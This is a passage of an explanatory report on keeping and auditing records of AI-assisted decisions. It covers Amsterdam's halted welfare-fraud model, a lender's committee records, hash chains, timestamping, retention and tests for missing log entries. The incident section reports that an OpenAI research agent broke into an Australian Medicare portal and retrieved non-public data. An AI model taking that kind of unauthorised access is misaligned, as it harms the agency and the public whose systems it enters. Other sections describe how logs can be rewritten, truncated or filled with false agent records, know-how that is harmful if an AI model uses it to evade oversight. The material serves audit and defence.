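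Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the model's threshold was probably too low for live use. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. More than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but would not have removed the bias as easily.

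Accounts of the pilot disagree about how well the model performed. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, with hardly any improvement in identifying the applications that deserved one. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, but its result on bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may be comparing different things. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, but it worked from totals that the city calculated and could not inspect individual cases.

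Staff wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city could not have been certain on either account of the pilot, so the decision did not depend on which account was right.

OpenAI had asked whether the doubts were strong enough to stop, while Amsterdam asked whether the evidence was strong enough to continue. Either approach can be reasonable, since a company that can withdraw an update in a day may accept more doubt than a city that sends investigators into people's homes. But the institution should write down which approach it is using before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who want to go ahead can treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

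Formal dissent also left a better record in Amsterdam. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates advised the city in writing to stop the project. The city removed some of the variables the council objected to, such as age, and carried on. Anyone reviewing the project can check that advice against what happened, whereas the feeling OpenAI's testers reported is much harder to check.

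But stopping meant going back to caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a decision to go back to the analog process". A good record would therefore include evidence about the alternative as well as the model.

Even this unusually open project had gaps in its records. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the adjusted model also differed from those in its published bias report, although the overall result was similar. Recording the exact dataset behind each test would have prevented these problems.

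The public record is also out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, on a Dutch government site, marks the model as out of use. But as of its last change in September 2025, the entry still included claims from before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff. It does not explain why the city dropped the model, so a resident reading it would think the city had abandoned a fairer, more accurate system.

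### When to tell people about an incident

Institutions also have to decide when to notify outsiders affected by their AI systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, in Australian time, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

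| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | Agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email during a daily check |
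| 15 September | Agency confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to tell the agency after documenting the incident. Better monitoring might fix the earlier delay, from June to August, when the company failed to notice the incident. The later delay resulted from how the company handled what it already knew.

OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants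 to rebuild trust* (2026).

Waiting has some benefits, because early findings can be wrong and OpenAI could report in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. But the agency did not need a full account to start repairing its server. While OpenAI investigated, the agency did not know about a weakness that somebody else might also find.

Information Age's timeline has no entry between 12 August and 10 September. Staff can leave a gap like that without ever deciding to, because finishing the investigation first seems like ordinary diligence. One remedy is to treat every delay in notification as a waiver. On the day staff confirm that an AI system has affected outsiders, a named person either notifies those outsiders or records a reason for waiting and a date when the waiver expires. That person must then justify each extension.

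The record should also include proof that the right people received the message. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator. If the lender discovered that its agent had used outdated payslips, emailing an applicant's old address would not count as telling the applicant.

### The record the credit committee should have made

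The lender's credit committee had two honest ways to make officers stricter on borderline cases. It could approve a defined policy based on a relevant study or, if it had only a concern, sign a temporary waiver of the rule that policies need evidence. The table shows both options, with invented entries.

| Field | Approval, with a study | Waiver, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse borderline applications if the repayment is over half of monthly income | Same |
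| Policy and version | Borderline policy, version 2 | Borderline policy, version 2, temporary |
| Applies to | Applications scoring within five points of the approval threshold on model version 7 | Same |
| Who decided | Names of the chair and members, and how each voted | Same, plus one member who owns the waiver |
| Evidence | Full default study, with its date, dataset and model version | None; collections staff report more missed payments |
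| What the evidence leaves open | How refused applicants would have repaid; results for self-employed people | Whether the missed payments came from borderline loans at all |
| Strongest objection, and who made it | Complaints manager: the rule is only as good as the income figure | Same |
| Response to the objection | Officers must check the payslip's date before refusing | Same |
| Alternative considered | Raising the approval threshold for everyone | Waiting for the study |
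| End or review | Review after six months, or when the model version changes | Expires after 30 days |
| What would reverse it | Borderline loans default no more often than others | Study finds no rise in defaults on borderline loans |

The decision row replaces an instruction such as "be stricter" with a defined rule. The analyst who did the study should write the row on what the evidence leaves open, since a committee member who wants the policy has a reason to keep it short. Recording votes discourages members from assuming that someone else checked the figures.

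The review conditions deal with old versions. When engineers replace model version 7, the software can search for every policy that depends on it and send each one back to its owner. If the waiver expires, the policy disappears from the officer's form, so officers can no longer cite it.

For the refused applicant, the committee would probably have had to use the waiver. It might still have refused the loan, because the outdated payslip could have put the repayment over half of monthly income. But a reviewer would have known immediately that the policy was based on concern about missed payments, and could have searched for every refusal made under it. The officer might also have caught the error if they had followed the duty to check the payslip's date.

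### Citing evidence that nobody weighed

One objection is that committees will fill in these records without changing how they decide. They will agree on a policy informally, then ask an analyst for a study that supports it and cite that study. The lender would make the same bad decision but have a better-looking file, and a regulator might trust the decision more than it deserves.

This will sometimes happen, and no record can prove what a committee member was thinking. Requiring a citation is still worthwhile because it gives other people something to check. A reviewer can test "The default study supports refusing these applicants" by opening the study, whereas "The committee considered the matter carefully" is almost impossible to disprove. If the study covers a different model version or reaches the opposite conclusion, the citation counts against the people who made it, and they can't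 claim that nobody told them.

The lender can make empty citations harder. Before the analyst runs the test, committee members can state what result would change their minds, much as Amsterdam set its conditions before the pilot. Each member can also independently record a provisional view before the meeting, so that any disagreement is on record before the chair speaks. The trail can list every test that staff ran on the question, including those nobody cited. If analysts ran five studies and the committee cited the only favourable one, a reviewer would see the other four.

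These measures take time, and they can make people cautious about commissioning tests whose results they may have to explain. The lender should keep them for decisions near the top of its ranking, such as changes to credit policy or the model, and let staff approve a new email template with a one-line record.

A committee can weigh its evidence honestly and still make the wrong decision. OpenAI says it considered its testers' concerns and launched anyway. It could later explain what evidence it had and how it had weighed that evidence, so it could identify its mistake as trusting measurements that did not cover the problem, and change its review process.

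## Protecting the record and deciding who may read it

In a dispute, the committee's record and the officer's form are convincing only if the lender can show that nobody changed them after the complaint arrived. The lender can't show this with an ordinary database, because an administrator can change an entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, though it can't always prevent them. The lender also has to decide who controls the log, how long to keep it and who may read it.

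### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, define it as a function for which nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same hash. If someone changes one word of a document, its hash changes too. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit (32-byte) hashes.

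Hashing each entry separately would not show whether someone had removed an entry or changed the order. A hash chain deals with this by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(e(i), h(i−1))

Here e(i) is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. The method goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which compares the problem to keeping a laboratory notebook, where numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide.

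Suppose the refused applicant complains and the lender discovers that the payslip was 14 months old. To hide the mistake, a manager changes the officer's reason to one that does not depend on income. The table shows three entries for application 4471, with invented four-character hashes and a starting value of 0000.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model recommends approval | H(entry 1, 0000) = 7c1e | 7c1e |
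| 2 | Officer refuses; the manager changes "Repayment is over half of monthly income" to "Unstable employment" | H(entry 2, 7c1e) = a94b | H(changed entry 2, 7c1e) = 30d7 |
| 3 | Lender sends the refusal letter | H(entry 3, a94b) = e52f | H(entry 3, 30d7) = 81c6 |

If the manager changes only the words, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 30d7, while the log still shows a94b. If the manager also replaces a94b with 30d7, the third hash no longer matches, because it was computed from the old value. The manager would have to replace the third hash and every hash after it.

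### What a valid chain can miss

Anyone who controls the whole log can easily replace every later hash, and the new chain would pass every internal check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that takes about 48 millionths of a second to record a typical event. At that speed, someone could rebuild a month of the loan desk's records, about 100,000 at ten per application, in roughly five seconds.

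Cutting entries from the end is even easier, since no later hash depends on them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The plain chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the final entry. Replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, as Ojewale and colleagues write, but only if the auditor knows from another source what the last entry should be.

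A hash chain also cannot show whether its entries are true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then altered aider's software to write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the software had hashed the false records correctly and nothing changed them afterwards.

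A hash chain remains valid even if an event was never logged. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if the audited party can omit a violation without changing any independent record, then no signature or hash on its own entries can establish that it followed the policy. A vendor that advertises "tamper-proof logs" may therefore be offering less assurance than a buyer expects.

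Detecting false or missing entries requires evidence written by someone other than the record keeper. If entries are cut from the end or the whole record is rewritten, a recent hash held by someone else is enough to detect the change.

### Putting the latest hash out of reach

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If a separate machine signs each entry, a manager who can edit the database but not use the key cannot forge a new chain, although someone who controls both still can. Signatures also do little to reveal that someone has deleted the most recent entries, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid.

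The lender can solve both problems by sending its latest signed hash to an outside timestamping service every evening. The service receives only the hash, not applicants' details. It adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. If the log later contains no entry with that hash, somebody has cut or rewritten the log, and the lender cannot plausibly deny having signed the earlier version.

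A dishonest service could backdate a timestamp to help a client. Haber and Stornetta make this difficult by having the service include details of the previous clients' requests in each certificate. A false certificate would then contradict those that other clients already hold. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust whoever checks it.

Publishing a hash makes that attack much harder. Bayer and colleagues suggest printing one daily in a newspaper, which libraries in many places then keep. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its hash appears in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020).

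A newer option is to post the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this for records of human approvals and agents' actions, while keeping the sensitive content off the chain. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only this outside copy exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally valid histories and shows them to different people. They estimate that posting a hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

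A blockchain is probably unnecessary for the loan desk. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider it worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. The lender and its regulator can agree on a timestamping service, though this might be harder for two companies whose agents deal with each other.

Whichever method the lender uses, someone can still change any entry written since the last outside timestamp. If the lender timestamps its records once each evening, a manager could rewrite that morning's refusal before then without detection. Timestamping after every 100 records would reduce the gap to about 43 minutes at the desk's average rate. A timestamp also shows only that an entry existed by a certain time, so it can't reveal that an entry was false when the officer made it.

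### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

With a plain chain, an applicant's lawyer who wants proof that entry 2 is in the log would need every entry from that one to the next trusted hash, including other applicants' entries or at least their hashes. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof.

To build the tree, the lender hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and so on until one hash remains at the top, the root. In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes:

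1. The hash of entry 4. The lawyer combines it with the hash of entry 3.
2. The joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The lawyer combines it with the result of the first step.
3. The joint hash of entries 5 to 8. Combining it with the previous result should give the root that the lender published.

The proof also has to show whether each hash goes on the left or the right, because the order affects the result. If the lender had altered entry 3 after publishing the root, the final hash would not match the published one.

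A proof for a log of N entries needs log₂ N hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. Twenty hashes are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, which the loan desk would take about ten and a half months to write. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes. In a larger test, Crosby and Wallach (2009) found in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a tree could show that an event belonged to a log of 80 million events with a 3-kilobyte proof. They estimate that a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

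A similar proof can show that today's log still contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies both kinds of proof for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. For a log of about a million entries, the second kind needs at most 21 hashes.

These proofs do not stop a log's operator from showing different trees to different people. Laurie and colleagues warn that this would defeat their own checks, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the roots they receive, or that the operator publish each root where everyone can see it. If the regulator and the applicant's lawyer hold different roots for the same evening, the lender has to explain the difference.

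Someone also has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not really tamper-evident if its operator knows nobody will check a given entry. The lender's internal auditors could request proofs for a random sample of entries each month, without telling the records staff beforehand which ones to expect.

### Who writes, administers and reads

Cryptography can expose a deletion but can't restore the deleted entry. If the lender loses its only copy of the records, the published hash proves only that something once existed. The lender needs a second copy under a different administrator, and rules about who can do what to each copy.

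| Job | Who does it at the loan desk | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Write entries | Gateway, loan software, officers through their form, committee secretary | Change or delete an entry |
| Run the storage | Records team outside the lending department | Read applicants' details, or delete anything early |
| Approve early deletion | Records manager and compliance officer together | Act alone, or delete a record under complaint |
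| Read cases | Complaints staff and internal auditors | Change an entry, or open cases outside their assignment |
| Hold the latest hash | Outside timestamping service | See any content |

The lending department should not control deletion because the audit examines its conduct. A manager worried about a run of bad refusals could shorten the retention period and let the evidence expire without forging anything, and the log would show a routine clean-up.

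Accidents can do the same damage. In an example Zhao invented for teaching, a company loses an hour of its permission records while moving them to new storage. Nobody can then tell whether a person had approved a particular email, so the auditor has to leave the question undecided and report the lost records as a separate failing. If the department under audit had moved the records itself, the auditor would also have to wonder whether the loss was an accident.

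A small lender may not have enough staff to separate all these jobs. It could pay an outside company to store the second copy, under a contract that prevents the head of lending from ordering early deletion. But formally assigning the jobs to different people achieves little if one person has the passwords to both copies.

### Keeping records until the outcomes are known

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for an audit of loan overrides, because a default may take a year to appear. Suppose auditors count defaults within a year of each loan to judge whether officers who approved loans against the model's advice in 2027 chose well. They cannot finish counting until December 2028, when the records from January 2027 will be almost two years old.

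If the lender deletes its logs after six months, the oldest records left in December 2028 will date from June 2028. The loan ledger will still show which 2027 borrowers defaulted, but not what the model had recommended or why the officer disagreed. Keeping the logs for three years would leave time to do the audit and answer questions about it. The four years in the Earnest settlement would allow more time.

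Six months is the legal minimum, but Article 26 of the Act also requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A credit model's purpose is to predict repayment, so a lender would struggle to justify deleting its logs before repayment is due. Banks and other financial institutions under EU governance rules have to keep these logs with the documents that financial services law requires, so they should check whether that law sets a longer period.

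The duty to keep logs covers only those under the organisation's control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the same limit applies to the companies that supply AI systems. If the lender's agent runs on a supplier's servers, the lender should check the supplier's official page for the default retention period for the exact product and settings it uses. Copying each record into the lender's own log as the agent works would be safer still, because a change in the supplier's policy then wouldn't destroy evidence.

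The lender can keep some records longer than others. For example, it could delete the image of a payslip after a year but keep the payslip's date, source and hash for three years. When someone complains about an application, the software should suspend deletion of its records and of the policy and model records linked to it.

Old hashes and signatures may also weaken as computers improve. Bayer and colleagues explain that a lender can renew a timestamp by stamping the document and its old certificate together, using a newer method, before anyone breaks the old one. Haber and Stornetta had earlier proposed stamping only the certificate, but Bayer and colleagues point out that this isn't enough if the weakness is in the hash function. Renewal will seldom matter for a three-year loan record, but it may matter for a mortgage, which can last for decades.

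### Objections to keeping these records

A three-year store of applicants' incomes and refusals is attractive to thieves, and an applicant may reasonably want the lender to delete this data. Both are strong reasons to store fewer details but weaker reasons to delete the whole record, because the same applicant may need it to challenge the refusal.

**Surveillance of workers.** Managers could use the timings on the officer's form to rank officers by speed, which would penalise those who read carefully. Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but notice alone does not limit monitoring. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveilling workers. The lender's staff policy could allow only auditors and complaints staff to see individual timings, and bar managers from using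 them to set targets.

**Trade secrets.** A supplier may refuse to hand over its agent's instructions or details of its model. The AI Act requires suppliers to give the provider of a high-risk system the information it needs to comply, but leaves trade secret protection in place. As a compromise, the supplier could keep the instructions and give the lender a hash of them on the day they take effect. If a court later orders the supplier to show the instructions to an independent expert, the expert can use the hash to check that they are the same ones. Until then, the lender has to rely on the supplier's description.

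**Exposure in lawsuits.** Good records will sometimes help an applicant who sues, particularly if the lender has treated people badly, so the lender's lawyers may object to keeping them. But the same records would help the lender show that an officer gave a lawful reason on the day of the refusal, before anyone complained. Without them, its defence may depend on what the officer remembers two years later. Deleting records on a fixed schedule is also easier to defend than choosing what to delete once a claim looks likely.

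Storage is a minor problem at the loan desk, where three years of full records would take up about 72 gigabytes. The time people spend reading them is a bigger problem. Nobody is going to read all 3.6 million records, so the lender will need good search tools and should expect to read samples.

### What privacy measures cost an investigator

Several techniques reduce what the log exposes, and each makes an investigation harder in some way.

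| Measure | What it protects | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: removing details from the reader's copy | Details that most readers do not need | Cannot test whether a removed detail affected the decision |
| Hash in place of content | Documents, if thieves copy the log | Can recognise a document that someone supplies, but cannot read one that everyone has lost |
| Separate encryption key for each record | All the records outside the investigation | Has to know which records to ask for |
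| Tiered access: more detail for fewer people | Names and documents, during routine reviews | Has to wait for approval, and may miss a pattern visible only in the full records |
| Logging of access | Applicants and staff, from casual snooping | Leaves a trail that could warn the person under investigation |

Redaction can break a hash chain, because removing an address from an entry changes the entry's hash. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues avoids this by storing the content separately and putting only its hash and a few basic details in the chain. The lender can then redact or delete the content while the chain stays valid. But if the applicant suspects that the officer refused the loan because of their address, whoever investigates will have to see it.

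A hash alone may not conceal a short value, because someone with the hash of a monthly income could hash every plausible figure until one matched. To prevent this, the lender can append a long random number to the income before hashing it and store the number under separate protection. The investigator then needs both the income and that number to check them against the hash.

Encryption keeps the content recoverable. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each event from the key for its batch, so an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand receives three keys, which cannot open the rest. This works as long as the lender chooses what to disclose. If a court orders the lender to hand over the batch key, the recipient can open every record in the batch, so small batches are safer.

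Destroying keys is also a way of deleting records, so it needs the same two approvals. Deleting one applicant's key achieves nothing if the lender can derive it again from the batch key. The lender would have to protect the other records in some other way and then destroy the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this always satisfies European data protection law, since the details left in the chain may still identify someone.

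With tiered access, an auditor might begin with officers' numbers, reason codes and decisions, then request names and documents for the cases that look wrong. This suits routine reviews but works less well for detecting favouritism, because an auditor who cannot see that an officer and an applicant share a surname has no reason to request their names. The compliance officer could check the full records for such links and pass on only the matches.

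Each time someone opens a record, the software should log an entry with the reader's name, the case and the purpose. If the manager who wanted to change the officer's reason had opened application 4471 on the evening of the complaint, the entry would show it. The lending department should not be able to read these entries, since they would also reveal which cases the auditors had opened.

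## Testing for missing records

Hash chains and access logs protect existing entries, but a log they protect can still be missing records. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that permits or refuses an AI agent's tool calls and saves each decision in a hash chain. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before writing it to disk, then crashed the database. Seven decisions that client programs had already received disappeared from the record. Every chain still passed verification because the crashes had removed only the newest entries.

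Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 agent records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. The best model caught about half of them, and human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37%.

Sampling entries from the log cannot reveal missing ones either. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the omitted items. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from shipping documents. The tests below also start from something outside the log.

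### Comparing the documentation with the log

Suppliers usually publish a list of the events their product logs. The auditor counts how often each event appears in last month's log and asks about any with no entries. A count of zero may only mean that nobody performed that action, so the next step is to perform it and check whether the log records it.

Datadog Security Labs tested for missing records in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Microsoft now lists 21 types of administrative event for the tool, with collection on by default. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four documented types of event were missing: changes to how users log in, changes to the agent's conversation logging, sharing and publishing. A security team would particularly want to see these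 events because they affect who can use an agent and what evidence it leaves.

Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed it in October. Datadog confirmed that month that all four types were being logged, but in November it found that the login and conversation-logging events were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published its findings that month, when the two events were still appearing only some of the time. The original gap is well established because Microsoft reproduced it, but the evidence for its return comes from Datadog alone.

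Datadog had also asked Microsoft about a fifth event. Microsoft replied that the logging was working as intended and changed the documentation. That may have been the right correction, but an auditor should keep a dated copy of the documentation, because comparing the logs with the revised version would show no gap.

An event can also appear under the wrong name. The forum user sachinajjaplar reported in *Copilot Studio Auditing* (February 2026) that changing an agent's login settings had produced an entry for changing its icon. Auditors should therefore search by time and account as well as by event name, and test one action at a time.

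### Performing known actions

The auditor can submit a test application at the loan desk with documents whose dates they know. They record each action and its time somewhere outside the lender's systems, then look for the matching entries in the lender's log. The staff who run the log should not know which applications are tests.

The test should include failures. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid detail, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs. A test that used only valid requests would have missed these gaps. The lender's auditor might ask for a payslip that does not exist, let a credit bureau query time out, or crash a test copy of the loan software just after an override.

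The auditor also needs to know that the test can detect a loss. Shaw gave each request a unique identifier and had the client keep its own list of the answers it received. With the database on its safer setting, no returned decision was missing from the record in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. That result is convincing because the same check had found the seven lost decisions on the weaker setting. The lender could switch off one source of entries in a test copy and see whether the auditor notices.

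The auditor should look for the entries in the copy of the log that investigators use, because records can disappear before they reach it. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that one common feed of Microsoft 365 audit data carries only about 40% of the activity by default, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing. Datadog's retests are a good reason to repeat the test after every software update, even if the system passed before.

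### Checking sequence numbers

If the gateway numbers its requests and the entries skip from 5,012 to 5,014, one entry is missing. Software can run this check every night at almost no cost.

The check works only if the gateway assigns the number before it sends the request. If the logging software assigns numbers as it saves entries, a request that never reaches the log gets no number and leaves no gap. Losing the newest entries also leaves no gap, so the gateway should send its latest number to the outside timestamping service each evening along with the hash.

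In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated losses from AI agents' logs and used the sequence numbers to estimate how many actions had taken place. Each estimate was a range meant to contain the true count 95% of the time. It did so in 94% of trials when records disappeared one at a time, but in none when they disappeared in blocks of 12, and in only 0.2% when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigns the numbers. Real outages tend to remove blocks of entries, so an unbroken sequence is weaker evidence of a complete log than it looks.

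### Reconciling the AI log with the loan ledger

Reconciliation means matching two independently kept records to find entries that appear in only one. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) tests an agent's log by requiring every change to the agent's files or data to have a matching record, and every record to have a matching change. The lender applies the same test to its AI log and its loan ledger, the system of record for official decisions.

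The auditor sets the audit period, then matches each decision in the ledger to the last recommendation logged for that application. Each entry can match only once, so repeated runs of the model remain visible as unmatched entries. The auditor then compares the recommendation and decision in each matched pair and checks any difference against the logged overrides. The table leaves out other AI entries, such as document fetches.

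| Count for the month | Number |
|---|---|
| Decisions in the loan ledger | 10,000 |
| Recommendations in the AI log | 9,940 |
| Matched pairs | 9,910 |
| Decisions with no AI record | 10,000 − 9,910 = 90 |
| AI records with no decision | 9,940 − 9,910 = 30 |
| Matched decisions that differ from the recommendation | 500 |
| Of those, overrides that someone logged | 420 |
| Unrecorded overrides | 500 − 420 = 80, or 16% of the 500 |

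Comparing only the totals would have suggested that 60 records were missing, when there are 120 mismatches. A manager who relied on the override log would also think officers overrode 4.2% of the matched recommendations, when the true figure is 5.0%. There may be more unrecorded overrides, because the 90 decisions with no AI record have no recommendation to compare them with. If all 90 were unlogged overrides, the total would be 170 out of 590, or 29%.

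The 80 unrecorded overrides may also be a regulatory problem. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) quotes a rule from the Basel international standards on bank capital that requires banks to have processes for monitoring cases where people overrode a model's rating or altered its inputs. The paper notes that frequent overrides might indicate a fault in the model, and an incomplete log hides that signal.

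The two records need a shared application number. Matching them by amount and date could pair records from two people who each asked for €5,000 on the same day. When Theodoro matched agents' records by what each action did instead of by an exact identifier, one set of estimates contained the true count in only 40% of trials, down from about 95%.

### Records missing from both sides

*DFAH-Bench* (2026) compared the records of financial agents with a second record made as each tool call finished. The comparison caught every call that the researchers had deleted from the first record and raised no false alarms, but it could not have caught a call missing from both records. Similarly, an outage at intake could remove a loan desk application from both the AI log and the ledger.

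The lender can estimate how many such cases exist with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. The AI log contains 9,910 of the ledger's 10,000 decisions, or 99.1%. If it also caught 99.1% of the decisions that the ledger missed, then the 30 AI records with no decision imply that a few more are missing from both:

(90 × 30) ÷ 9,910 ≈ 0.27

That is less than one application, even if all 30 leftovers were real decisions. The formula assumes that an entry missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other. An intake outage would violate that assumption.

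Theodoro tested this problem on a live system by shutting down the software that delivered two kinds of log. The range estimated from those two logs alone contained the true count in 10 of 277 usable runs, compared with 269 for a method that also used a record of the final state of the data. This favours comparing the AI log with a ledger of outcomes over comparing two logs that pass through the same software. A count of applications from the lender's website, kept by a different team, would be a useful third source.

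Independent records are worth this effort. When Dai and colleagues checked agent records against a record kept outside the agent's software, and vice versa, they caught all 28 false records that a hash chain had passed. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records.

### Finding the cause of each mismatch

A mismatch shows only that two records disagree. The table lists likely causes at the loan desk.

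| Mismatch | Innocent causes | Serious causes | Evidence that can separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 decisions with no AI record | Officers decided by hand during an outage; a collection setting dropped entries; the recommendation came in the previous month | Someone bypassed the model or deleted its entries | Outage times, the previous month's log, the document store's own log |
| 30 AI records with no decision | Applicant withdrew; decision came the next month; software retried a request; application was an auditor's test | Officer reran the model to get a better result; someone removed a decision from the ledger | Withdrawal notices, the next month's ledger, changes in inputs between runs, the ledger's edit history |
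| 80 unrecorded overrides | Form failed to save; model ran again after the officer decided; the two systems use different codes for the same outcome | Officers avoided giving reasons; a manager changed decisions afterwards | Form version, what the screen displayed, the ledger's edit history |

The auditor can learn more from how the cases cluster. If most of the 90 decisions date from one afternoon, an outage is the most likely explanation. If most belong to one officer, the auditor should look more closely, although that officer may simply handle the cases that the model cannot score.

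Ordinary faults can produce many leftover AI records. In Shaw's tests, 287 recorded decisions never reached the client, and another 4,548 arrived after its two-second deadline. A recorded recommendation therefore doesn't prove that an officer saw it.

Staff may also run a model repeatedly for a more serious reason, which is to get the result they want by changing the inputs. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 loan applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2010. Loan officers earned bonuses based on loan volume. They could not override a rejection by the scoring system, but they could change the inputs and run it again. They ran it 442,255 times in total, and reruns rose sharply when the first score fell just short of the cut-off. When the bank moved the cut-off, the rise moved with it. In one case, an officer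 reduced a customer's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000 and slightly raised the recorded income, which was enough for the loan to qualify.

Some reruns were probably honest corrections, but Berg and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of reruns was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, after controlling for differences between loans, customers and officers. Default rates were also higher when officers spent less time on each run. The loan desk's auditor should therefore look for runs a few minutes apart, with inputs that change in the applicant's favour and a first score close to the threshold.

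The bank's official systems kept only the last run, so reconciling them would not have revealed the earlier ones. The researchers could count the reruns only because one little-used risk management system had kept them all.

Sometimes the record that would show the cause is also missing. The auditor should then leave the cause undecided and name the missing record, as in Zhao's example of the lost permission records. For instance, if the lender has lost its outage records, the auditor should not accuse the officers of bypassing the model.

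### Sorting the gaps for repair

The repair depends on the kind of gap the auditor finds. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) sorts failures under the EU AI Act into categories, including five for logging and five for human oversight. The loan desk examples below are invented.

| Category | What is wrong | Example at the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| L-G1: event coverage | Log misses kinds of event that it should capture | Form does not log some overrides |
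| L-G2: log structure | Entries lack required fields, or a link between input and output | Recommendation has no application number |
| L-G3: retention | Organisation keeps logs for less than six months | Software deletes logs after three months |
| L-G4: automated capture | Staff keep the log by hand, or the system logs only a sample | Officers list overrides in a spreadsheet |
| L-G5: traceability | Entries do not identify the system version | Nobody can tell which model scored an applicant |
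| H-G1: oversight measures | Planned oversight is absent or incomplete | Policy requires second approvals that nobody gives |
| H-G2: interface | People cannot understand the system or intervene through it | Screen omits the payslip's date |
| H-G3: override capability | People cannot disregard, override and reverse outputs in time | Officer cannot stop a payment after a mistaken approval |
| H-G4: notification | System sends no automatic alerts | Nobody learns that a credit bureau query timed out |
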